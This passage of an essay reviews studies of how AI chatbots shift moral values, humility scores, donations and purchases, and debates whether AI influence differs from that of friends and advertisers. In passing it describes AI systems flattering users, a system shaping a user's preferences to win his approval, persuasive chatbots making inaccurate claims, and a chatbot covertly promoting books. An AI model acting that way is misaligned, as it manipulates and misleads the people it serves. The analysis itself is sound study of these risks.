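| Attachment to rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Attachment to outcomes | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Even after two weeks, these differences are larger than the 0.36 standard deviations by which one open conversation moved people's views on an economic policy in Kalla's experiment. But the comparison favors the moral chatbots. Each number in the table is the gap between two groups whose chatbots argued for rival principles, and there was no control group that talked to neither chatbot. The participants also discussed 20 dilemmas rather than one policy.

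The sample is also small, with about 60 people per group, so the 95% interval for the first two-week difference is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The lasting effect could be modest or very large. Another 34 people dropped out before the end.

A more serious problem is that the follow-up questions used the same dilemmas people had discussed. Suppose a chatbot convinces Dana that it is wrong to push one person off a bridge to save five. If she gives the same answer two weeks later, she may have become more attached to moral rules, or she may just remember what she decided about the bridge.

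The second experiment partly tested this. Its 274 participants included a control group that answered the dilemmas without a chatbot, and participants also gave their views on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots hadn't been told to discuss. The rule-based chatbot increased people's attachment to rules by 0.77 standard deviations, and people more attached to rules tended to be less willing to vote for any of the proposed policies, from legal euthanasia to compulsory vaccination. The outcome-based chatbot's influence on people's values had no detectable effect of this kind on their policy views.

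That suggests a change in values could spread to other opinions. But the result comes from a statistical model that attributes part of the difference in policy views to the change in moral scores. This is valid only if nothing else explains the link. The study also had no follow-up, so we don't know whether the effect on policy views lasted even a day.

The other moral experiment, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, is smaller still. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes, either about an act they had rated or about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the acts again.

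When the chatbot argued that an act wasn't so bad, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of acts people hadn't discussed fell by 0.2 over the same period, so the lasting effect was about half a point. The shift toward stricter judgments was larger, but only 26 people contributed to it.

The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, defending acts that people had rated above 5 and criticizing acts they had rated below 5. But extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle anyway, which could explain the shift. If Dana gives an act a 9 because she is in a bad mood, she will probably give it an 8 next time, whoever she has talked to. The control ratings can't fully reveal this drift, because they mixed high and low scores that would drift in opposite directions. The researchers say that further checks ruled this explanation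 out.

Even so, the evidence is thin. After the researchers left out two people with unusual scores, the probability of an overall difference this large arising by chance at two weeks was 4.3%, just under the usual cutoff of 5%. A few different answers could have raised it above the cutoff. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts, which we might expect to change if their values had.

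### Being open to being wrong

A larger and better controlled study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, looked at intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that your own beliefs may be wrong. In it, 400 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 in three stages of about four minutes each. In one group, the chatbot explained intellectual humility and asked people to apply it to examples from their own lives. The control group talked for the same time about subjects such as pets or firefighters. Two weeks later, 346 of them answered the questionnaire again.

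The conversation raised people's scores by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, both immediately and at the follow-up. The paper calls this a moderate effect of 0.46 standard deviations, a figure it gets by dividing by the standard deviation of people's changes. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores, as most of the persuasion studies do, gives about 0.25. The change was large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation in a person's answers for only 14.5% of the treatment group and 4.5% of the control group.

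The questionnaire has people rate statements such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." After 12 minutes with a friendly chatbot that treats humility as a virtue, people know which answer sounds good. They may have become humbler or just learned to describe themselves as humble. Researchers could find out by testing whether these people are more willing to change their minds when shown good evidence, but the study didn't do this.

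### Giving money to charity

It is harder for people to make themselves look good when they have to pay for it. In the Save the Children experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people in the UK received a £1 bonus and decided how much of it to give away. Before deciding, they chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about a neutral subject. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

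Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence arose partly because the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers, and partly because donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked them again. People who had talked to the AI now gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The top of that interval is about a third of the AI's original lead, so at least two thirds of that lead had probably disappeared.

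The AI was very good at getting people to donate once, but it doesn't seem to have made them more generous supporters of the charity. Perhaps they cared more about the cause for a few weeks and then forgot about it. Some may have felt they had already done their share. A researcher who measured only the first donation might have concluded that the AI had changed people's moral priorities.

The stakes were also very low. It is easier to give away a pound you received a few minutes ago than to set up a monthly payment from your salary.

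### Choosing differently and wanting something different

An assistant can change what someone chooses without changing what she wants. Researchers can test for a change in what she wants by giving her a new choice later, without the assistant, in which one option costs her something. The donation experiment did all of this, and the effect had mostly disappeared. The book experiment made people pay to keep their choice, but it didn't check whether they picked similar books the next time. The moral and humility experiments retested people without the chatbot, and most of the effects remained, but the questions were the same as before and people gave up nothing by answering.

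Good evidence shows that AI can easily redirect a purchase when the options are close, but the evidence that it can give people new tastes or values is much weaker. The two-week results on moral values are worth taking seriously because they point in the same direction, but showing that values are easier to move than political opinions would take a study with thousands of people and new dilemmas at the follow-up.

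Political research found that people are harder to persuade about things they already know, and this seems to hold outside politics. Ads for well-known brands have almost as little effect as ads for well-known candidates, while people are easier to persuade about ballot measures and unfamiliar products. An assistant that recommended a different coffee every week would probably have little effect on what Dana drinks. But a persuasive chatbot can have a much larger effect when she is choosing between things she barely knows, and she may act on its advice the same day, so the political findings are a poor guide to those choices.

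For a large purchase, one changed choice can matter even if Dana's tastes stay the same. Suppose she was almost indifferent between the second-hand car and the electric one, and the assistant led her to choose the electric one. She drives it every day, gets used to the quiet and comes to dislike gas stations. By December she strongly prefers electric cars. The assistant changed her preference by only half a point in the spring, and the rest of the change came from owning the car.

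## If friends, media and advertisers already shape what people want, why single out AI?

Dana came to prefer electric cars mainly by driving one every day, and few people would object to that. People get most of their wants in similar ways, from what they own, whom they live with and what they watch. So a skeptic can grant that the assistant changes what Dana wants, even a great deal, and still see nothing to worry about. This is the parity argument:

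1. Friends, relatives, news media and advertisers constantly shape what people want.
2. People accept this as a normal part of life, and it calls for no special concern.
3. The influence of AI assistants doesn't differ from it in any way that matters.
4. Influences that don't differ in any way that matters deserve the same treatment.
5. So the influence of AI assistants calls for no special concern.

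The first premise is true and the fourth is hard to deny. The second and third are more doubtful.

### How strong is ordinary influence?

Friends tend to want similar things, but that could be because people choose friends who resemble them. Bruce Sacerdote avoided this problem in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (2001) by studying first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigned them roommates at random. Roommates affected each other's grades and decisions to join fraternities, but not each other's choice of major.

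Even a stranger can have some influence within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who initially opposed a UK policy stance. After a text conversation with a human, between 24% and 34% of them supported it, depending on the group of persuaders, compared with 48% after a conversation with an AI. Some of these people might have changed their answers anyway.

The AI did better, but a friend or spouse has years to make up the difference. On strength alone, an assistant doesn't clearly stand out from the people in Dana's life.

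### Do wants count less if someone else created them?

Economists had a similar argument about advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, that producers create many of the wants they satisfy. They do this passively, when one family buys something and the neighbors start to want it too, and deliberately, through advertising. He thought that people's desire for goods can't justify making more of them if making the goods created that desire.

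Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the demons came uninvited, we should applaud his efforts to find those goods. But if he had raised the demons himself, and getting the goods only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons. Galbraith's harsher example is a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and fails to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

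Galbraith also thought that if advertising can create a want, the want can't be very urgent, because urgent wants like hunger arise without it.

In a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), Friedrich Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought that only the wants for food, shelter and sex were probably innate. But he denied that this makes the other wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before someone wrote them, and his own taste for Jane Austen didn't originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. He argued that if a want had to come from within to matter, nearly all of human culture would be worthless.

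Hayek was right on this point. Dana's wish to stay in nursing isn't worth less just because a conversation with an assistant helped her form it. Anyone who objects to AI influence because they think real preferences come from inside a person would also have to object to most of what people care about.

But part of Galbraith's argument survives. The literature teacher and the doctor with the car both create the demand they meet, and the demand is real in both cases, since an injured pedestrian does want a hospital bed. We approve of the teacher for some other reason, perhaps because we think a life with books is better. So satisfying a want is a poor defense of having helped to create it. For the same reason, Dana's satisfaction in December is a poor defense of her assistant.

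Hayek also argued that no single producer can determine what people want. Each producer's success depends on what the others do and on everything else that influences the customer. He thought that even if each customer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other customers would soon offset it. But he conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity".

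Hayek's defense of ordinary influence therefore depends on people having many influences that nobody coordinates. That may be less true of AI. If Dana's neighbors all chose their cars with the same assistant, their example would repeat its advice instead of offsetting it. This could matter even if the assistant only nudged each of them.

### Does advertising change tastes or only knowledge?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, rejected the assumption that ads change tastes. They proposed treating tastes as stable and roughly the same in everyone, and explaining changes in behavior by changes in prices, incomes, skills or knowledge.

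In their model, people want goods for what they can produce with them, such as prestige or good health. The simplest version is

Z = g × x

where *x* is the amount of a good that a person buys, *g* is how much of what she ultimately wants she thinks she gets from each unit, and *Z* is the total. If the good costs *p*, then each unit of what she ultimately wants costs her *p*/*g*.

Suppose Dana buys coffee to stay alert on night shifts. Her usual brand costs $4 a cup and keeps her alert for an hour. An ad then convinces her that another brand, also $4 a cup, would keep her alert for an hour and a quarter. She now expects an hour of alertness to cost $3.20 ($4 / 1.25) instead of $4, so she switches, though she values alertness exactly as much as before.

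Stigler and Becker explain acquired tastes in a similar way. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so she gets more out of each hour of listening. On this view, Dana learned from a year of driving to get more out of an electric car, but what she ultimately wants stayed the same.

Even if assistants, too, only change what people know, as a skeptic could argue, their influence can still be harmful. Stigler and Becker write that the knowledge an ad produces may be "real or fancied", and *g* rises just as much if Dana believes something false. If the assistant exaggerates how far the car can go on one charge, she ends up with the same loan whether we say it changed her tastes or her beliefs.

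Their approach does suggest asking whether the beliefs are true, which is a useful test. But the test is harder to apply when the assistant tells Dana nothing new and just keeps bringing up running costs until they matter more to her. Stigler and Becker also admit that nobody can directly prove that tastes are stable. They defend the assumption because they think it explains more than the alternatives.

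Becker later gave other people a larger role. In *Accounting for Tastes* (1996), he treated past experiences and social influences as two kinds of capital that people accumulate, and used them to analyze habits, addiction, peer pressure and advertising. He and Kevin Murphy also analyzed ads using the economic theory of complements, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the book. Complements are goods that are worth more together, as an electric car is worth more to someone who has a charger at home.

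### Do people really leave ordinary influence alone?

People worry about many accepted influences, contrary to the second premise of the parity argument, which holds that such influences call for no special concern. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, Robin McKenna acknowledges that we depend on others for much of what we know and gain a great deal from it, but he also describes long-standing objections to propaganda, marketing, and public health campaigns that hide complications to win support. Many countries ban false advertising. Doctors have a duty to act in their patients' interests, and financial advisers often have to say who pays them.

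The parity argument confuses the claim that AI influence is nothing new with the claim that it needs no attention. If an assistant's influence resembles that of friends, newspapers and advertisers, the first claim may follow, but the second doesn't, because several of those influences get a lot of attention. The implications of the resemblance depend on which of them we compare AI with.

| Source of influence | What usually protects the listener |
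|---|---|
| A friend | She knows his opinions and interests, and he has to face her if his advice goes wrong |
| A newspaper or TV channel | Everyone can see the same report, so rivals and critics can dispute it |
| An advertiser | She knows that it wants to sell her something, and the law may forbid it to lie |
| A doctor or financial adviser | The adviser has professional duties and can face penalties for breaking them |

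Dana's assistant resembles all of these in some ways. But she asks it about her health, money and career, often because it knows more than she does, and she can't easily check its answers. Those are the usual reasons for giving professional advisers special duties. If her assistant is most like a doctor, treating similar influences alike supports giving its developer special duties too.

A skeptic can reply that such duties suit licensed experts with paying clients, and that applying them to every casual conversation would make assistants too cautious to be useful. A friend who tells Dana to take the office job has no professional duty to her. The skeptic may be right, but deciding which rules suit AI advice still requires giving it some attention.

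That leaves the third premise, that AI influence doesn't differ in any important way from the kinds people already accept. Critics have proposed several differences, and skeptics have a reply to each.

### One system talking to millions of people

Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about rent control. Each friend pushes in his own direction, and the pushes have a standard deviation of 10 points. Many people move a long way, but some become more favorable and others less, so the pushes mostly cancel in the average. The average of *N* independent pushes has a standard deviation of 10/√*N*, which for a million people is 10/1,000, or 0.01 points.

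Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which pushes each of them half a point in favor. These shifts don't cancel out, so the average shift is also half a point.

| Number of people | Typical average shift from separate friends (points) | Average shift from one assistant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

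Dana's friend influences her 20 times as much as the assistant does. But in any group of more than 400 people, the assistant typically moves the average further. An influence too small for any user to notice could therefore decide a close vote on rent control in Dana's city.

The skeptic can object that real friends aren't independent. They watch the same news and follow the same fashions, and even a tiny correlation between their pushes keeps them from fully cancelling out. In a very large group, the standard deviation of the average push is about 10 × √*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two friends' pushes. If *r* is only 0.0025, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, as large as the assistant's push.

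Television has pushed millions of people in the same direction for decades, so shared influence didn't begin with AI. But that doesn't support the skeptic's case for leaving AI alone, because shared influence is a large part of why people worry about who owns TV channels.

Another reply is that AI companies compete, so their assistants' pushes may cancel out, but competition helps less than we might expect. Suppose four equally popular assistants each lean by about half a point in unrelated directions. Their average push is then typically 0.5/√4, or 0.25 points. Matching the million friends' 0.01 points would take 2,500 such assistants. Companies that train their models on similar text may also end up with similar leanings.

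Competing influences also cancel out only where the competitors disagree. Ads for two brands of car partly cancel out when people choose a brand, but both encourage people to buy a car. Competing assistants may recommend different phones, but every company that offers an assistant benefits if people consult assistants more.

Flattery is different because it pushes people in opposite directions. An assistant that agrees with everyone makes both supporters and opponents of rent control more certain that they are right. The average opinion may not change, so a study that measures only averages could miss the effect. Competition may not reduce flattery either, since people in experiments preferred the AI that agreed with them.

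The skeptic can also point out, as Hayek did, that people have other sources. Dana can read reviews or talk to her brother, but she may do so less often once she has an assistant. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin mentions data showing that people click through to source websites less often when they see an AI summary. In the Google DeepMind experiment, some participants also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Both findings are reasons not to assume that other sources will always correct the assistant, though neither shows that people stop consulting them.

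### Serving the preferences it shapes

Galbraith's doctor fills his hospital by creating patients. An AI system could have a similar incentive without anyone intending it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system that maximizes Bob's approval does best by making him easier to please.

Training can turn this into a loop. Suppose that a developer trains its assistant on users' ratings, and that the first version praises new cars a little too much. This raises users' liking for new cars by 0.5 points. They then give higher ratings to answers that recommend new cars, so the next version praises new cars more and adds another 0.3 points. If each version adds 60% as much as the one before, the total shift approaches

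0.5 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.25 points

which is two and a half times the original push. If each version added more than the one before, the shift would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as users running out of money. The numbers are invented, and with a feedback of 10% instead of 60%, the loop would add almost nothing.

The skeptic can reply that such feedback loops are common. Shops stock what sold last year, and newspaper editors learn from readers whose tastes they helped to form. Married couples adapt to each other for decades. Feedback can also correct mistakes. If Dana regrets the loan, she may give the assistant's next suggestion a bad rating.

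But this kind of correction works only if the person is unhappy with the result, and Bob is delighted with his conspiracy theories. Shops and newspapers can have the same problem. However, people often take users' satisfaction as proof that an assistant is doing its job, while they don't usually take rising car sales as proof that a car ad served its viewers well.

Dana's brother is also harder to change. He will probably go on disliking electric cars whether or not she approves, whereas a developer can replace an assistant with a version that users rate more highly. Telling people things they don't want to hear is one of the most useful things a friend can do, and an assistant trained on approval may stop doing it.

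### A helper whose motives are hard to see

The vigilance that Mercier describes, and McKenna also relies on, protects Dana when she sees a car ad, because she knows the company wants her money. She has less reason to suspect an assistant, because she went to it for help and it usually helps.

Simon expects people to learn to discount chatbot claims they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and news outlets they distrust. That seems more plausible for politics than for purchases, because most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting particular books.

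An assistant may also have no motive to hide. McKenna considers the complaint that AI has no "skin in the game". A person who argues for something either believes it or wants to look as if they do, but a chatbot will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that there is nothing wrong with it. He replies that this can be an advantage, because people often lie when they have something to gain. A colleague who would have to cover Dana's shifts has a reason to talk her out of leaving nursing that the assistant lacks.

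The company that runs the assistant does have interests, though. McKenna assumes that AI systems have no intentions, so he looks at the intentions of whoever deploys them. Dana can usually guess what her colleague wants, but she would find it much harder to guess whether a company gains anything when its assistant recommends a particular car.

### No one in the conversation to disagree

When Dana discusses electric cars with her assistant, no one else joins in to mention the resale value. The skeptic can reply that the same is true when she reads a novel, listens to a sermon or talks alone with her brother.

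An assistant is also much better than Dana's brother at presenting views it has just argued against. If she asks for the best case against electric cars, she gets it in seconds. So talking to an assistant could expose her to more disagreement than talking to the people she knows, most of whom may have similar opinions.

But she has to ask, and she is most likely to ask when she suspects something is missing. Both cases also come from the same model. In a real debate, each side has a reason to find the weak points in the other's argument. If the model gives a weak version of the case against electric cars, no opponent is there to notice.

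Outsiders can sometimes notice a slant that Dana can't. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and look for a pattern, which they can't do with Dana's brother. That is an advantage of AI over ordinary influence, but this testing works best for slants that show up in short answers to standard questions. A slant that appears only after months of private conversation, in which the assistant draws on what it knows about Dana, would be much harder to find.

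### What would people have listened to instead?

The most important skeptical reply is that AI influence may have all of these problems, but we still need to ask what it replaces. Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot is the difference between what happens when someone uses it and what would have happened otherwise, not a fixed property of the chatbot.

Suppose Dana asks an AI assistant what an electric car would cost to run, and her estimate ends up 10% off. If she would otherwise have asked her brother and ended up 40% off, the assistant has helped her a lot. But if she would have read a careful consumer report and ended up 5% off, the same answer has done some harm.

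Tappin applies this to a well-known study in *Science*, which reported that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The humans in that comparison were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit or advice columnists. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the researchers compared a flattering AI with one that didn't flatter. In one case, the second AI was told to view the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Most people who have argued with their sister talk to a friend instead, and the friend may well take their side more than the chatbot would.

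Chatbots look better or worse in other studies, too, depending on the comparison.

| Compared with | What researchers measured | How the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| No research at all | Accuracy of beliefs about crime rates and vaccine safety | Better |
| Searching the internet | The same | No clear difference |
| Material written by experts | Accuracy of beliefs about science | Sometimes as good or better, sometimes worse |
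| Fact-checks designed by researchers | Telling true headlines from false ones | Worse |
| Watching YouTube or sitting alone | Loneliness after 15 minutes | Better |
| Chatting with a stranger online | The same | About equal |

Most of the accuracy studies used now-outdated versions of ChatGPT, so current models might do better. Tappin also notes that the loneliness study never compared the chatbot with spending time with friends or family, the comparison many people worry about most.

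AI political persuasion may look less alarming when compared with ordinary political ads. Chatbots told to persuade make many inaccurate claims, but Tappin points out that ordinary ads are full of spin and selective facts. If a campaign replaced misleading ads with a somewhat less misleading chatbot, voters would be better informed. He doesn't think this excuses the chatbots, since we should want them to do better than the average ad.

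The law also needs a comparison. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, even if it meant no harm. But as far as Tappin can tell, neither the act nor its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. If Dana sued over her car loan, a court could ask what she would have bought without AI, with a different version of the assistant, or after talking to her brother, and the answers could differ.

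This argument improves on the simple parity argument because it replaces a general comparison with a question that researchers can answer. They can ask people to keep diaries, track what they do online, or pay some of them to give up chatbots for a month. But the answer may not favor AI. Someone with a well-informed friend may be worse off relying on the assistant instead. The alternatives also change as more people use AI. Tappin gives the example of someone who would once have called a friend, but the friend is now busy with a chatbot.

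### Who supplies the arguments?

McKenna, by contrast, thinks AI may never be much more persuasive than people are, and he sees nothing irrational in changing your mind because a chatbot gave you good reasons. Like Tappin, he compares chatbots with the alternatives. He thinks a very knowledgeable friend is better than a chatbot, but a badly informed one is worse, and few people have a friend who is knowledgeable about everything. He worries instead about how much persuasive material AI can produce and who controls it.

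Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of all of them alone, so people rely on others for them, through conversation, news media, universities and think tanks. McKenna calls this the marketplace of arguments. Ideally, it gives people a fair sample, with the main arguments on every side and the weaker ones in proportion.

AI could distort the sample of arguments people hear because it can produce thousands in minutes, while a person needs time to work out and publish one. Also, only a few companies can afford to build the leading systems, and those companies could end up deciding which arguments most people hear. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if the companies meant well and every argument were good, because the arguments people didn't hear might also be good.

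The skeptic can fairly reply that AI-written articles won't dominate anything if nobody reads them, however many there are. The cost of building a persuasive system is less of a barrier than McKenna suggests, since researchers have trained even a laptop-sized model to persuade well.

But a small model on a laptop doesn't come with millions of users, so McKenna's worry is most convincing for the assistants that people already consult. If a million people ask about rent control and all get the same three arguments in the same order, those arguments will shape the debate without anyone having to flood the internet with them. A fourth argument that the model tends to leave out may disappear from the debate, even though nobody decided to suppress it.

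McKenna is less sure about a related worry, which he takes from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that people who know only their own side of a question don't really understand it. If everyone in a society relied on AI summaries, there might be nobody left who had worked through the evidence behind them. McKenna takes this seriously but can't see clearly why people would stop investigating for themselves just because summaries were available.

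He also warns that rules on persuasive AI could cause political fights. Suppose a health service uses a chatbot to encourage people to get a new vaccine. A rule might allow this if the chatbot's claims are true and it presents the other side fairly. But people who distrust the vaccine will deny that the claims are true and see the chatbot as propaganda. Requiring every assistant to be balanced would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide what counts as balanced.

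### Better advice for each person, shared mistakes for everyone

Tappin and McKenna can both be right, because Tappin asks what a particular person would have heard otherwise and McKenna asks what happens to the mix of arguments in a whole society. An assistant could improve what one person hears while damaging that mix.

In the example of the million friends, suppose each push is now an error, meaning the distance between what a person ends up believing and what the evidence supports. People who ask their friends end up about 10 points off, but in different directions, so their errors mostly cancel and the average opinion is off by only 0.01 points. People who ask the assistant all end up half a point off in the same direction, so the average opinion is also off by half a point. The assistant therefore makes each person's typical error 20 times smaller but the error in the average opinion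 50 times larger.

Which of these matters depends on the decision. If Dana buys the wrong car, she bears the loss herself, and someone else's opposite mistake doesn't help her. She should prefer the assistant for a choice like this. In a vote on rent control, people's opposite mistakes can cancel out, so a small error that everyone shares could do more damage than large errors that vary from person to person.

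Real friends share many of their mistakes, so the damage would usually be smaller than in this example. If the friends' errors had the correlation of 0.0025 used earlier, their average opinion would typically be half a point off too. The assistant would then make each voter much more accurate without making the vote less accurate. To tell which case is more realistic, researchers would have to measure how similar people's mistakes are with and without AI, as well as how far AI moves the average person.
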